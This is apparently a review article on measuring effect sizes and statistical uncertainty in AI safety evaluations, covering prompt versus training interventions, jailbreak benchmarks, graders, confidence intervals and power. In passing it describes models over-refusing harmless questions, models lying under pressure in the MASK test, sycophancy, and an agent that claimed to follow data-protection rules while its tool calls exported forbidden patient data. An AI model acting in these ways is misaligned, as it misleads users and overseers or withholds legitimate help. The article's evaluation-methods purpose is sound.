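# Effect sizes of prompt changes and structural interventions in AI safety evaluations

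## What can be changed, and what the tests measure

Companies and researchers test large language models for safety by giving them a fixed set of requests and scoring the answers. The score is usually a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses or the share of questions on which it lies. The score changes when someone rephrases the requests, gives the model different instructions, trains it further or puts a filter in front of it. An effect size is how much the score changes when only one of these things is altered.

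*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli et al., 2026) tested two such changes on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. Both were meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests in a more supportive way. The first was a long system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. The model refused 59.0% of the 200 harmful questions in XSTest with no system prompt and 78.5% with the new one, an increase of 19.5 percentage points. Refusals of harmless questions also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0%. The second change was to retrain the model on 7,019 pairs of a request and a supportive refusal. Without a system prompt, the retrained model refused only 17.0% of the harmful questions.

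On another test, SORRY-Bench, retraining cut the model's compliance with harmful requests from 17.1% to zero, while the new system prompt cut it to 13.6%. Retraining therefore had the larger effect on both tests, but it made the result on the other test worse. Any comparison of prompting with retraining has to state the test, the direction of the change and the effect on harmless requests.

### From wording to weights

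Prompt-level changes, which include rewordings, new instructions and added examples, alter only the text given to the model. Structural interventions alter the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its internal activations (the values it computes while it runs) or the software around it. They include steering, further training, the choice of training data and filters outside the model.

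| Change | What it alters | Who can make it | Cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Phrasing, format or punctuation, with the meaning meant to stay the same | User, in their own message; developer, in the system prompt | Almost nothing | Restore the old text |
| Instruction change | What the prompt asks for | User or developer, as above | Drafting, testing, a longer prompt | Delete the instruction |
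| Examples in the prompt | Sample requests and answers shown to the model | Mostly the developer | More text to process on every request | Delete the examples |
| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | Anyone who runs the weights | A modest calculation, no training | Stop adding the vector |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Weights | Model maker; anyone with downloaded weights | Training data and hours to weeks of computing | Go back to a saved copy |
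| Selection of pretraining data | The text from which the model first learns | Model maker | A new training run from the start | Train another model |
| Filters and permission checks | Software around the model | Developer or hosting company | Building the check, then running it on every request | Switch it off |

A rewording keeps a prompt's meaning, as when "write a tutorial" becomes "can you teach me", while an instruction change alters it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) made instruction changes by appending to a system prompt either an order to verify that each action is authorised or an order to call tools proactively. Developers can reverse such a change within minutes. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Meta's Llama 2 model fully refused 38% of harmless questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Meta removed the prompt after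 this and other criticism.

A system prompt is easy to change, but it is less binding than a setting in ordinary software. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that models learn in training to give the system prompt precedence, and that no program enforces it. When they gave one prompt between one and 20 rules, the pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Real prompts that they collected from public app stores contained 5.1 rules on average.

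A developer can also demonstrate the wanted behaviour by placing sample exchanges in the prompt, such as a harmful request followed by a refusal. This is still an instruction change. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe defences built on such demonstrations and on reminders to answer responsibly. Many of the defences they tested stopped attacks well but significantly increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

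Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Researchers commonly obtain the vector by running the model on contrasting prompts, such as one that asks for honesty and one that asks for lies, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Customers who can use a model only through a company's website cannot steer it this way.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples, while reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. The computation required varies widely. Barmina and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-weight model against a continually updated pool of attacks, which took 16 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors. A developer can return to an earlier copy of the weights, but cannot recall copies that other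 people have already downloaded.

The effect of pretraining data is harder to isolate. Mazeika and colleagues compared 33 models and found that resistance to attack varied greatly between model families but hardly at all with size within a family. They took this as a sign that training data and procedures matter more than size. But families differ in both pretraining and safety training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

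Filters and permission checks don't change the model. A filter reads the request or the answer and can block it. A permission check inspects an action the model attempts through a tool, such as a database query, and allows or blocks it.

### What the tests ask

Refusal tests present harmful requests and count how many the model turns down. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes once someone plugs in a USB stick. Testers usually disguise the requests with one of many attack methods. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) designed *SORRY-Bench* to cover topics more evenly, because earlier test sets had several times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. Their test has ten requests on each of 44 topics ("Write a racist tweet" is typical), and they rewrote all 440 in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion and translation.

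A model that refused everything would earn a perfect score on either test. XSTest exposes such a model by pairing harmless questions with harmful ones that look similar, such as how to kill a Python process (a routine computing task) and how to kill a person. It has 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones, all written by hand. Cui and colleagues automated the idea by having a language model turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming, such as a request to describe how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They collected 80,000 of these harmless requests, including a harder subset of about 1,000, and added 600 toxic prompts to catch models that comply with everything.

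Honesty tests have to separate lying from being wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this in *The MASK Benchmark* by asking a model about the same fact under different conditions. One item concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Neutral questions establish the model's answer when nothing is at stake. A "pressure prompt" then creates a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, the item counts as a lie, whether or not the neutral answer was correct. Evasion does not count as a lie, so a model can improve its honesty score by dodging the question.

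Misuse tests of agents, which are models that can operate other software, check what the agent does. AgentHarm scores both how often an agent refuses a harmful task and how much of the task it completes. Cartagena and Teixeira built a test with mock tools in six regulated fields. In one scenario, the user asks a pharmaceutical assistant to gather everything on the patients in a clinical trial, and the test records whether the model queries the patient records. A refusal test that checks only text would have passed one response they report, in which the model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while it called the tools that fetched and exported the forbidden data.

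### How graders produce a rate

Nobody reads tens of thousands of answers by hand, so most tests rely on a grader, a language model or a fixed rule that labels each answer as harmful, refused or honest. The rate is the average of the labels. Mazeika and colleagues write the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that get the harmful behaviour out of the model, as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

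where x₁ to x_N are the test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to one of them, y is the harmful behaviour in question, and the grader c returns 1 if the answer exhibits y and 0 if not. If 30 of 200 answers earn a 1, the rate is 15%.

Seemingly minor choices in test design can change the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted answer length alone could change it by up to 30% when the grader searched for set phrases, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments). Tests also define success differently. HarmBench requires only a clear attempt, so a keystroke recorder that does not run still counts. Xie and colleagues count an answer as compliance if it gives substantial help with the request, even if it opens with an apology. An answer that opens with "Sure" but gives nothing useful counts as refusal.

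Graders differ in price and in accuracy:

- Keyword rules look for phrases such as "I cannot". Cui and colleagues found that their results differed from those of GPT-4 by 2.4% on one model and 1.2% on another.
- Small trained graders learn from human labels. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 labels and trained a grader that agrees with people over 80% of the time and scores a full test run in about ten seconds.
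- In MASK a language model extracts what each answer asserts, and a program does the comparison. The final labels matched manual ones in 86.4% of a 150-item sample.
- Cartagena and Teixeira apply fixed rules to the tool calls themselves. Even these misfire: 3.8% of legitimate control runs triggered them.

The wording of a grader's instructions can also shift the rate, but the choice of what to grade matters more when comparing prompts with retraining. Refusal and harmlessness are different properties. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests for both, and the scores disagreed on 9,653 (about 11%). In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no recognisable refusal, yet the harm grader rated it safe. Fine-tuning can affect the two properties differently. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), training on harmful data sharply reduced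 refusals, while a keyword-based harm score fell for some of the models because it counted set terms regardless of context. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a harm grader with the SORRY-Bench refusal grader on fine-tuned models and found that they agreed less on smaller models, possibly because those models' answers are less coherent.

Barmina and colleagues attribute the retrained Qwen3.5-27B's collapse on XSTest to narrow training data, which covered only five subjects, including self-harm, drugs and weapons. That may be right, but SORRY-Bench also extends far beyond those subjects, and the same model complied with none of its requests. The two tests used different graders with different definitions of refusal. A reply that offers only sympathy and helpline numbers counts as a refusal under SORRY-Bench's definition because it doesn't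 help with the harmful request, but a grader looking for an explicit refusal could miss it. The published rates alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the grading.

### Nuisance and treatment

Barmina and colleagues also ran the original model with a one-line system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". Although this prompt doesn't mention safety, refusals of XSTest's harmful questions rose from 59.0% to 63.0%, or eight questions out of 200, and compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 17.1% to 13.2%.

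The score change from adding a one-line system prompt would distort a safety comparison between two models if only one of them had the line. For a developer who wants a safer product, that change is a treatment effect, and on SORRY-Bench the single line did as well as the long safety prompt. The long prompt's measured benefit therefore depends on the baseline. On XSTest, it gained 19.5 points over an empty system prompt and 15.5 over the single line. On SORRY-Bench, it gained 3.5 points over the empty prompt and nothing over the single line.

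The two purposes call for different experiments. To study a nuisance, researchers vary the wording in many ways that shouldn't matter, hoping for no effect, and report the average and the spread. To study a treatment, they compare a change that should matter with a control and check for side effects such as over-refusal. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) includes both kinds of variation in one design. It uses eight families of system prompt with different priorities, such as refusing requests that may enable harm or answering the user directly. Each family is written at three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. The families are treatments, and the three wordings of a single combination are nuisance variation.

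Confusing nuisance variation with the effect of an intervention leads to bad arguments. A score that barely moves between paraphrases is no evidence of how much an added safety rule would help. If adding the rule moves the score by 20 points, that doesn't make the test unreliable, because the rule was supposed to move it. Structural changes can also be a nuisance to the evaluator. Mazeika and colleagues warn against graders that run on a company's closed model, because the company can change the model without notice.

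### Two hard cases

Whether an intervention counts as a prompt change or a structural one depends on what is present when a user's request arrives. A practical check is to delete the added text at that moment and see whether its effect remains.

An intervention that uses prompts only during training is structural, because its effect is stored in the weights and remains when the prompts are absent at test time. Ren and colleagues compared an honesty instruction in the system prompt with a method of this kind, which trains adapters, small sets of extra weights. The method puts each training input into two templates, one that asks for honesty and one that asks for dishonesty, and takes the difference between the resulting activations. It then trains the adapters to shift the model's activations in the honest direction on the plain input, so the training signal comes entirely from prompts. Other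 structural interventions of this kind are context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it did with one, and inoculation prompting, in which trainers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training and drop the request afterwards.

Mazeika and colleagues divide defences differently. They class system prompts with safety training as "model-level" defences because they separate the model from the software around it. This division is useful for assembling layers of defence, but less useful for comparing effect sizes, because it puts prompt text that any developer can delete in the same category as training runs, which few can afford.

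A system prompt learned by optimisation is still a prompt-level change, because the result is text that anyone can paste in or delete. A program proposes many candidate prompts, runs each on a set of test questions, keeps the best and repeats. This process resembles training and can take as much computation. Research on attacks gives an idea of the scale. GCG, a method that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, needs about 20 minutes on an A100 processor to produce one string for a model with 7 billion weights, and it needs access to those weights. An optimised prompt also needs the safeguards of training, above all fresh questions for the final test. HarmBench reserves 410 of its 510 behaviours for that purpose, and developers may not tune on them.

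A prompt search can also produce "soft prompts", which are learned vectors that replace words at the model's input and correspond to no readable text. Only someone with access to the model's internals can insert them, so they belong with steering rather than with prompt changes.

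## Measuring the size of an effect and its margin of error

To compare the effect of an added safety rule with that of a round of retraining, evaluators need a common unit and an estimate of how much each score could have changed by chance. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Several standard measures express the difference between two proportions, and they can rank the same two defences in opposite orders.

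### One fall on several scales

Suppose one defence lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 40%, and another lowers it from 11% to 1%. Let p₁ be the rate before the defence and p₂ the rate after.

- The percentage-point difference is p₁ − p₂.
- The relative reduction is (p₁ − p₂) / p₁.
- The odds ratio is [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and a ratio of 1 means no change.
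- Cohen's h is 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, with the angles in radians. For the first defence that is 1.571 − 1.369 = 0.20, and for the second 0.676 − 0.200 = 0.48.

| Measure | 50% to 40% | 11% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Relative reduction in successful attacks | 20% | 91% |
| Relative increase in failed attacks | 20% | 11% |
| Odds ratio | 0.67 | 0.08 |
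| Cohen's h | 0.20 | 0.48 |

A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 40% and one that cuts it from 11% to 1% each prevent 100 more successful attacks in every 1,000, so the percentage-point difference suits someone who counts harmful answers avoided. It omits the attacks that still succeed, which number 400 with the first defence and 10 with the second. If an attacker can keep trying and each attempt is independent, the first defence raises the average number of attempts needed for a success from 2 to 2.5, and the second raises it from about 9 to 100.

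The relative reduction reflects that gap, but it depends on which outcome one counts. If one counts failed attacks instead of successful ones, the 50%-to-40% defence shows the larger relative change. A relative figure can also make a small change sound large. For example, a fall from two harmful answers in 200 to one is a 50% reduction.

Counting the opposite outcome inverts the odds ratio, so 0.67 becomes 1.5, but the strength of the effect stays the same. Readers easily mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of rates. When a rate falls from 50% to 40%, the odds fall by a third but the rate falls by only a fifth. When a defence reduces the rate to zero, neither the odds ratio nor the relative reduction depends on the baseline. The retrained Qwen3.5-27B's fall from 17.1% to zero on SORRY-Bench gives an odds ratio of 0 and a relative reduction of 100%, as would a fall from 1% to zero. Cohen's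 h is 0.85 for the first fall and 0.20 for the second.

A rate near 0% or 100% varies less by chance than one near 50%. The arcsine evens this out, so a given h is about equally easy to detect anywhere on the scale. But h has no everyday meaning. Cartagena and Teixeira found that the share of runs without a forbidden tool call ranged from 74% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the system prompt, and from 21% to 50% for DeepSeek V3.2. These ranges span 21 and 29 points, yet both have an h of 0.62. Cohen's labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8) come from behavioural science and have no connection with harm. Readers can work out every measure in the table if a study prints both rates, but usually not if it prints only one summary figure.

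### Shares of variance

Experiments with many models and prompts often report partial eta squared instead. It compares the variation that goes with one factor to the variation that no factor accounts for:

η²ₚ = SS(factor) / [SS(factor) + SS(error)]

SS stands for sum of squares. For a factor such as the choice of model, it is the sum of the squared differences between each model's average and the overall average.

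Gupta and Tanwisuth ran their prompt families on 13 models and analysed the 312 resulting combinations of model, family and clarity. Partial eta squared for how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests was 0.914 for the model and 0.080 for the prompt family. The values for how readily a model refuses at all were 0.942 and 0.286. (A later section explains these two signal detection measures.) The eta squared values depend on which models and prompts the researchers chose, so they can't show that training matters several times as much as prompting.

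The strength of that dependence can be calculated from the published statistics. If the 13 models' average separation scores had been half as far from their common mean, with everything else the same, the sum of squares for model would have been a quarter as large, and its effect size would have fallen from 0.914 to 0.73. If the eight prompt families' averages for readiness to refuse had been twice as far apart, their effect size would have risen from 0.286 to 0.62. Gupta and Tanwisuth's models ranged from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and a narrower selection of models or blunter prompts could have produced such changes.

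The name "partial eta squared" is also misleading. The measure leaves the other factors out of the denominator, so the values for different factors can add up to more than 1, as 0.942 and 0.286 do. Prompt family has a partial eta squared of 0.286 but accounts for at most 2.3% of all the variation in readiness to refuse, so the same result can be reported as 29% or as 2%.

The error term depends on the design too. Each of the 312 data points pools answers to as many as 850 requests, but only 28 to 30 for the three proprietary models. More requests per point would reduce the noise and raise partial eta squared even if the models behaved the same. The analysis also fitted no interactions between model and prompt, so if a prompt helps one model and hurts another, that variation counts as error even though it is an effect of prompting.

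The figure for the model wouldn't measure the effect of safety training even if it were perfectly stable, because the models, like the families in HarmBench, differ in pretraining as well as safety training. Isolating the effect of safety training requires comparing one model before and after it.

### The margin of error on one rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is then

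SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

for n independent questions, and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way. For Qwen3.5-27B's original refusal rate of 59.0% on XSTest's 200 harmful questions, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 52% to 66%.

For a difference between two independent rates, the standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The long safety prompt's 19.5-point gain on those questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so it is clearly larger than chance would explain. The four-point gain from "You are a helpful assistant" has a margin of almost 10 points, so it could be due to chance.

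The formula fails near zero. If a model gives no harmful answers, the standard error is also zero, as if the tester knew the true rate exactly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses an exact method for such cases. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence.

The right interval also depends on what the rate describes. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all questions of that kind (generalized accuracy). According to *New Report*, a summary of their work by the US standards agency NIST, two models may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM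 Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that several benchmarks report intervals that reflect only repeated attempts at the same questions. OpenAI reports such intervals in its system cards and warns there that they can be too narrow. Attackers don't limit themselves to the requests in a benchmark, so a safety claim usually needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy.

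### Repeated runs of the same item

Many testers put each request to the model several times. Ten answers to one request tell them less than single answers to ten requests, because answers to the same request tend to come out alike. Kaur gives the standard correction, the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and effective sample size = n / DEFF

Here m is the number of answers per request and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. Even a weak correlation can widen the margin of error considerably when m is large. With 25 answers per request and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 290 independent ones.

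Rewrites of one request also form a cluster. SORRY-Bench has 20 rewrites of each of its 440 requests, or 8,800 prompts in total. If ρ were 0.3, these would carry as much information as about 1,300 unrelated prompts.

A simpler way to handle repeated runs is to average the scores for each request, then compute the standard error from those averages. Miller recommends this and gives a formula for the standard error when questions come in related clusters. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions in many languages, treating the translations of each question as a cluster raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, clustering the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

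Repeated runs still help somewhat because they reduce the noise in each request's score. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

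Researchers also have to state what they counted. In the Claude 2 model card, which Kaur cites, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts drew an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. The percentage of answers that were harmful would be more relevant to users, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

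### How many answers a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent answers needed in each arm of the comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. To detect a rise from 30% to 42%:

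n = 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.244) / 0.0144 ≈ 250

To detect a rise from 30% to 33%:

n = 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.221) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,800

A difference a quarter as large therefore takes about 15 times as many answers. In terms of Cohen's h, the formula is n = 15.7 / h². *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that flatter or defer to users, applies this formula to its own design. Its 200 answers per group are enough to detect an h of 0.28 or more, but detecting an h of 0.20 would take 393 per group.

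The formula can also be solved for the difference, which gives the minimum detectable effect. Cartagena and Teixeira put it at about 12 points for 252 answers per group and a 30% baseline. But those answers came from running each of 84 set-ups three times. If ρ were 0.5, the 252 answers would be equivalent to 126 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect would be 17 points. If the three runs always gave the same result, it would be 21 points. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge the problem and repeated their tests with one randomly chosen run per set-up. Of the 16 differences between system prompts that had been significant after correction for multiple tests, 13 remained significant.

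The minimum detectable effect is most useful when a study finds no significant effect. In the same experiment, blocking forbidden tool calls changed how often models attempted them by at most 4.5 points, which was not significant. According to the paper, a true deterrent effect of five points could easily have gone undetected. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers must set bounds in advance for what counts as negligible and then show that the whole interval lies within them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model.

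### What pairing saves

The formula above assumes that the two arms use unrelated questions. Most safety experiments put the same questions to the model before and after a change, so some of the chance variation cancels out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared questions needed:

n = 7.85 × [p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ − 2ρ√(p₁q₁p₂q₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where q is 1 − p and ρ is now the correlation between the two outcomes on the same question. With ρ = 0.5, detecting the rise from 30% to 33% takes about 1,900 questions instead of 3,800 per arm. With ρ = 0.8 it takes about 750.

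In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). One model's outcomes under two similar prompts are probably more strongly correlated than the outcomes of two different models, so pairing would cut the number further.

The saving depends on how many individual answers change, which can't be worked out from published rates. On XSTest, "You are a helpful assistant" produced a net gain of eight refusals. If eight questions switched to refusal and none switched back, chance would produce a result this one-sided less than 1% of the time. If 20 switched to refusal and 12 switched back, chance would produce an imbalance this large about one time in five. Both cases fit the published rates, so a study that compares two prompts should report the number of switches in each direction.

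Miller calculates that fewer questions, 969, are enough to detect a three-point difference if the questions are paired and scores don't vary randomly between repeated answers to the same question. Multiple-choice tests can meet the second assumption because a researcher can read off the probability the model assigns to each option. Refusal tests score whole written answers, so they need more questions or repeated runs.

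### Noise from wordings and graders

So far, the formulas have taken the wording of the prompt and the choice of grader as given. Messing treats both as further sources of error. Simplified, the variance of a score is

Var = σ²(items)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(graders)/M + interactions

for N items, V wordings and M graders. Adding items shrinks the first term and leaves the wording and grader terms as they were. A test with one wording and one grader can therefore produce a very narrow interval around the wrong value. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals from a single combination of wording and grader contained the average over all combinations only 78% of the time.

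Messing compared three language models as graders for AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the score, and graders' disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grader's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but its interaction with the choice of grader accounted for 12.4%. Across Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Like partial eta squared, the shares depend on which graders and wordings were tested, and Messing advises running a small pilot for each new test.

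These figures describe the uncertainty of a single score, but the difference between two scores can be more certain. If the same grader scores the answers before and after a change and is equally strict with both, it will distort the difference much less than either score. It can still distort the difference if it treats the two sets of answers differently, as may have happened with the retrained Qwen on XSTest.

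Messing estimates the terms with a hierarchical, or mixed, model, which gives every item and wording its own offset from the average and estimates how widely each kind of offset varies. Keller and colleagues applied the approach to 22 models and three capability benchmarks. NIST describes two sets of reasoning tasks and reports that models averaged about 83% on both. The word problems about tables varied widely in difficulty, but results on each question tended to be consistent. The logical fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty, but results on each one were less consistent. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the margin of error more for the fallacies test, and new questions would reduce it more for the tables test.

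Hierarchical models need more assumptions than Miller's formulas. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the two approaches agree when the correlation between questions within a cluster is the same for every cluster. When some clusters are much more repetitive than others, a simple hierarchical model applies one average correlation to all of them, while Miller's formula works directly from the data.

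### Why best-to-worst ranges grow

Studies of rewording often report the gap between the wording with the highest score and the one with the lowest. That gap tends to grow with every wording a researcher adds, because a new wording can widen the range and can never narrow it. For k wordings whose scores vary normally with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is

E(range) = 2σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_k)]

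where the Zs are independent standard normal values. It comes to 1.1σ for two wordings, 1.7σ for three, 2.3σ for five and 3.3σ for twelve. A study with twelve wordings will therefore report nearly twice the gap of a study with three, even if the model is equally sensitive in both.

The gap also grows with the number of wordings in real data. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one grader score the same HarmBench answers under 12 versions of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a gap of 24.2 points. The 12 published rates imply an average gap of 10.4 points between two wordings picked at random and 15.7 points across three. The standard deviation over all 12 is 8.8 points. Zhang's 95% interval for the gap, 20.4 to 28.7 points, accounts for the choice of requests but not of wordings, so another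 12 wordings could well give a gap outside it.

Sampling noise widens the range further. Suppose 12 wordings have no effect, the true rate is 30%, and a tester runs each wording on a separate set of 250 requests. The standard error of each rate is 2.9 points, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 9.4 points.

An average treatment effect is the mean score with the treatment minus the mean score without it. It can be zero or negative, and unlike a range, it doesn't tend to grow as wordings are added, though the estimate becomes more precise. A safety rule that cut harmful answers by 15 points would look weaker than Zhang's 24.2-point range, even though its effect would be almost one and a half times the typical difference between two of the wordings. A fair comparison is between the treatment effect and either the standard deviation across wordings or the average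 difference between two of them. If a study reports only the range, dividing it by the constant for that number of wordings, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For DeepSeek V3, this estimate is 7.4 points, while the actual standard deviation is 8.8.

Ranges grow as more versions are tested, which also rewards developers who test many and publish the best. Messing cites Meta, which tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4 and published only the top score. Messing estimates that if a single automated grader and a single wording replaced the human voters, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add 56 rating points. Averaging over three graders and five wordings would reduce the gain to 32 points.

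### How many published comparisons would pass

Many papers compare results without checking whether the differences could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give rates without confidence intervals. The audits that recheck results have not used a random sample of published safety comparisons, so the overall share that would pass is unknown, but several audits give partial counts.

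Kaur calculated the power of eight safety test sets to detect a halving of the harm rate. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, none reached 80% power. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7%, AdvBench, with 520, had 22.6%, and the largest set, with 2,100, had 59.3%. Reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts per arm. For a fall from 8% to 4%, half of the sets were large enough. These calculations ignore the pairing that comes from running the same prompts on both models. In the best case for a paired design, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails, detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 1,600 prompts, which is still far more than HarmBench or AdvBench contains.

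Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in a test of 299 prompts would be less than 5%, and seven of Kaur's eight sets are at least that large. A benchmark on which a model gives no harmful responses can therefore be good evidence that its harm rate on such prompts is below 1%, even if it is poor evidence that the model is safer than its predecessor.

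Checks of individual studies give mixed results:

- *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) retested OpenAI's claim that its o1 model improved on existing models both in refusing harmful requests and in answering harmless ones. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public tests of 250 and 313 prompts, one difference was significant (p ≈ 0.004) and the other was not (p ≈ 0.12). OpenAI's larger internal tests did support the claim.
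- In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), 35 of 52 reported model biases (67%) had confidence intervals that excluded zero. The average effect was 3.4 points.
- *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how graders respond to changes in their prompts. In 36 of 87 combinations, the minimum detectable effect was larger than the effect reported.
- In the sycophancy study, the pooled effect of 12.8 points had over 99% power, but comparisons for individual models had only 42% to 80%.
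- *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tested whether agents leak private information, published its minimum detectable effects: 11.7 points for the main study and 17.2 for a smaller one. All four of its headline differences were well above them.

The most systematic count covers capability tests. Kotawala checked whether each gap on two leaderboards was large enough for a test of that size to detect with 80% power. This is stricter than ordinary significance, since the gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. On the first leaderboard, 29 of 40 comparisons passed, and 26 passed after correction for the number of tests. Before that correction, every gap above five points passed and every gap of two points or less failed. Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, five of the nine gaps between neighbours passed, but only three did once Kotawala accounted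 for correlation between questions on the same subject. Gaps are generally harder to detect on a safety test like HarmBench, whose standard text set is a thirtieth of the size of MMLU-Pro.

The correction for multiple tests has to cover every comparison a researcher made, including those left out of the paper. The software library *evalci* (2026) enforces this by running all pairwise comparisons and adjusting them together. Apparent differences between models can also disappear when the margin of error accounts for the software around an agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing added the variation between agent programs running the same models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

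## Rewording with the meaning unchanged

Rewording can leave a safety score unchanged or move it by almost 90 percentage points, depending on the model, the text being reworded and the scoring method. Evaluators can reword the request, the scenario or system prompt around it, or the instructions to the grader.

### Early format tests and their scoring

Research on rewording began with capability tests. Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed whitespace, separators and layout in prompts that contained worked examples. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, reports that accuracy varied widely between plausible formats and that the best format for one model was often a poor choice for another. *JudgeSense* reports that the largest change in accuracy from formatting was 76 points.

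Some of that sensitivity came from crude scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models on six capability tests with 12 prompt templates each. When they scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by the probability it assigned to each option, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another language model checked its written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

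Fixed rules can do as well if they recognise equivalent answers. On MATH, where a program simplifies algebraic expressions before comparing them, model rankings were about equally consistent under both methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.96.

Individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. In a safety test, these changes matter even if they cancel out in the average, because a user may need only one harmful answer.

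### Rewording the request

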